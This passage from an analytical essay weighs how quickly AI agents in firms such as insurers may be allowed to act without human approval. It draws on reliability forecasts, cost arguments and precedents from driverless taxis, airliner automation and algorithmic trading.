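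Rabanser and colleagues place reliability in the middle of this sequence, at the product development stage, before the human and organisational obstacles. On this view, even a perfectly reliable agent would be delayed at the next stage, where the firm has to decide who is responsible and how staff roles change.

The best reply is that agents use software firms already own, so adopting them doesn't require new buildings. Suppliers can also upgrade every customer overnight, and coding agents can help replace the old systems that hinder them. Developers have changed their habits faster than factory owners did. In GitKraken's surveys, the share of developers who work mainly by delegating tasks to agents nearly quadrupled in nine months.

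The reply is convincing about how quickly firms can start using agents, but less convincing about permissions, because upgrading an agent overnight doesn't change who is responsible for a wrong payout.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance system until 2022, makes a different argument for slow growth. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. He said his team added two or three nines in roughly five years at Tesla. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same pattern in agents.

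The extrapolation also implies that each additional nine of reliability takes a constant time. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold cut in failures on tasks of a given length takes about 13 months on the half-life model and 22 months on the Weibull model. Karpathy's experience at Tesla works out at 20 to 30 months per nine. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about two on how long progress will take, but hardly at all on its shape. Going from 99% to 99.999% reliability on eight-hour tasks would take another three and a half years on the half-life model and five and a half on the Weibull model.

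The best reply to Karpathy is that a firm can sometimes make an agent more reliable without waiting for a better model. Unlike a car making a turn, an agent can redo a calculation before anyone acts on it. Where there is a good way to check the result, as in matching payments to invoices, a single retry can add up to two nines of reliability. Nobody has such a check for deciding what a policy covers.

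Rabanser and colleagues ask whether general methods, such as letting models reason for longer and training them by trial and error, might improve every aspect of reliability together. The answer would settle much of this dispute. If these methods don't, developers will have to work on consistency, robustness and other aspects one at a time, and the horizons will be a poor guide to when agents become dependable.

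### The case for fast growth

The most common argument for fast growth in autonomy is competition. If one insurer pays small claims in five minutes and its rivals take two days, customers may switch, and the rivals will feel pressure to drop their approval step. The forecast that work with many approvals will change first relies on this kind of reasoning.

But a firm can shorten a queue without giving up human approval. If a handler's check costs $2 on a $250 claim, the insurer can hire enough handlers to check every claim within the hour and still spend less than 1% of the payout. A law that requires a human decision also binds every competitor in that market. Competitive pressure to drop human approval should therefore be strongest where even a short wait loses money, as in stopping a fraudulent card payment or repairing a service that has gone down.

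Cost gives firms a steady incentive to remove human checks on agents' work. An insurer that pays a person two dollars to check each of 10,000 small claims a day spends $7.3 million a year, and the sum grows with volume. But the agents' own costs can make the savings relatively small. IT-Online reports a forecast that firms running agents in IT operations on uncapped, usage-based prices will exceed their expected costs by more than 50% through 2027. Exame's *Custo, risco e falta de controle* (2026) describes a simulated software company, run with models from 2025, in which the most successful agent took nearly 30 steps and cost more than six dollars per task. At that price, the agent costs more than three times as much as a two-dollar check, so removing the check saves less than a quarter of the total.

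In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on agent software would rise from 206.5 billion dollars in 2026 to 376.3 billion in 2027. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin also predicted that autonomous business would eventually create more work for people. Both predictions could be right if companies hire people to guide and check a growing number of agents. Spending is a poor measure of autonomy because a company can spend twice as much on agents that all wait for approval.

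The speed of recent progress is the strongest argument for expecting agents to become more autonomous, because it has already made many cautious judgements about them obsolete. A limit that a firm set for a model with a one-hour time horizon may make no sense for one with a 16-hour horizon.

Fast progress can also make it harder to build trust in agents. Suppose an insurer wants 3,000 trial decisions before it lets an agent pay claims alone, and it handles 1,000 such claims a month, so the trial takes three months. If the insurer upgrades its model every four months and repeats the trial each time, the agent works without approval for only one month in four. The insurer could skip some upgrades or test new models on old claims, but it would still have to choose between using the newest model and keeping one it knows better.

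### Driverless taxis

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In August 2023, California's regulator let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The project took 11 years to reach its first public driverless service and about four and a half more to reach that volume.

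Some forecasts were much too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. People had seen cars drive themselves well in demonstrations and underestimated how long it would take to fix the remaining failures, which is consistent with Karpathy's argument.

Waymo extended its cars' autonomy one area and type of road at a time. Within the permitted area, the car drives without a person approving each turn. The company began in a few suburbs with wide streets and good weather, then added denser cities, and offered the public rides on motorways only in November 2025. Remote staff advise the software in unclear situations, but the software still does the driving. An insurer could extend an agent's autonomy in much the same way, by giving it full control of one kind of small claim and then another.

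Testing alone could not have justified the early permissions for self-driving cars. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Regulators let the companies start small and watched more frequent events, such as injuries. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the mileage was still too low to compare deaths.

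Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, so the regulator judged Cruise and its conduct rather than the technology as a whole.

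Driverless taxis differ most from business agents in how evidence accumulates. Waymo writes the software, runs the cars and is responsible for crashes, and every mile adds to its record on a single task. Each insurer has its own policies, old systems and exceptions, so a successful trial at one is weak evidence that an agent will work at another. But an agent doesn't need a fleet of expensive vehicles, and it can pass an uncertain claim to an employee, whereas a car that stops for help can block the road. Autonomy could therefore spread much faster within one well-tested process than driverless taxis spread between cities, though companies would have to repeat the testing for every new process.

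### Airliners

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an aircraft autopilot in Paris in 1914, and in June 1965 a British European Airways jet made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit more than 60 years after that landing.

Automation removed whole roles from airline cockpits but kept the pilots, who had final authority. Long-haul airliners of the 1950s often carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the first two. In 1981 a US presidential task force judged that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and manufacturers designed cockpits without a flight engineer.

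The next reduction in cockpit crew has stalled. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, but a 2025 study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Automation has gone further in one respect on small aircraft. In 2020 the American regulator certified a Garmin system that lands the plane by itself if the pilot is incapacitated, because the plane would otherwise crash.

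Two pilots are also cheap compared with what they protect. If the second pilot costs an airline $200 an hour on a flight with 180 passengers, the extra protection costs about $1.10 per passenger per hour. An insurer that pays $2 to have someone check a $250 claim gets far less protection for its money. The long use of second pilots is therefore weak evidence that people will keep approving small claims, but stronger evidence that they will keep approving changes that could shut down a payments system.

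Even with people in charge, accidents have happened when control passed between them and the machine. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled a flyable aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor on each. The crews could not recover, and 346 people died. Regulators grounded the type for about 20 months. A firm whose staff take over from an agent only in emergencies should expect the same difficulty, though its staff will usually have more than a few minutes to respond.

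The comparison with aviation also fails because a plane can't stop in the air, while most business processes can wait. An insurer, for example, can hold a suspicious payment until the morning. Aircraft manufacturers also test fixed code for years and rarely change it, whereas the model behind a business agent may change several times a year. Firms could therefore hardly meet aviation's demanding standard of evidence without slowing their upgrades.

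### Algorithmic trading

Share trading is the precedent in which people gave up approving each action fastest, in little more than a decade. In the late 1990s American regulators made it easier for electronic trading venues to compete with the old exchanges, and in 2001 prices moved from fractions of a dollar to cents, which favoured computers that could profit from tiny price differences. By January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was citing estimates that high-frequency firms accounted for more than half of trading in American shares.

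Automated trading programs bought and sold within a fraction of a second, so they couldn't wait for a trader to approve each order. Trading without approval was also easier to accept because most trades were small, the firm's own money was at risk, and profit and loss quickly showed whether a strategy worked. People still controlled the strategies, the amount of money at risk and the decision to switch a program off.

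The safeguards mostly came after failures. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Within weeks the SEC approved automatic pauses for single shares, and in November 2010 it adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders against financial limits before they reach the market. None of these measures restored human review of each trade.

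Two years later, a failure at the broker Knight Capital showed how much damage can occur when such limits don't work. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on its servers but missed one, where an old function began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than 460 million dollars. According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm 12 million dollars for breaking the new rule, and a rival soon bought it.

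Knight's program followed fixed code, so an automated system can become unstable without a language model. A hard limit on the total value of the program's trades would have stopped the loss early, whatever was wrong with the software. For an agent that pays claims, the equivalent is separate software that caps total daily payments, together with a switch that stops all payments. European rules have required trading firms to have a similar switch since 2018.

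Payments resemble trading in that they are numerous, individually small and easy to add up, and the firm can set limits in money. This suggests that an insurer could stop requiring human approval for small claims within a few years if it enforced good limits. But a trading program works from prices and quantities, and its owner learns within seconds whether it is losing money. An agent that reads letters and invoices has to interpret text that a fraudster may have written, and the insurer may discover a wrongly rejected claim only months later, when the customer complains. Daily caps limit wrongful payouts, but they don't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.
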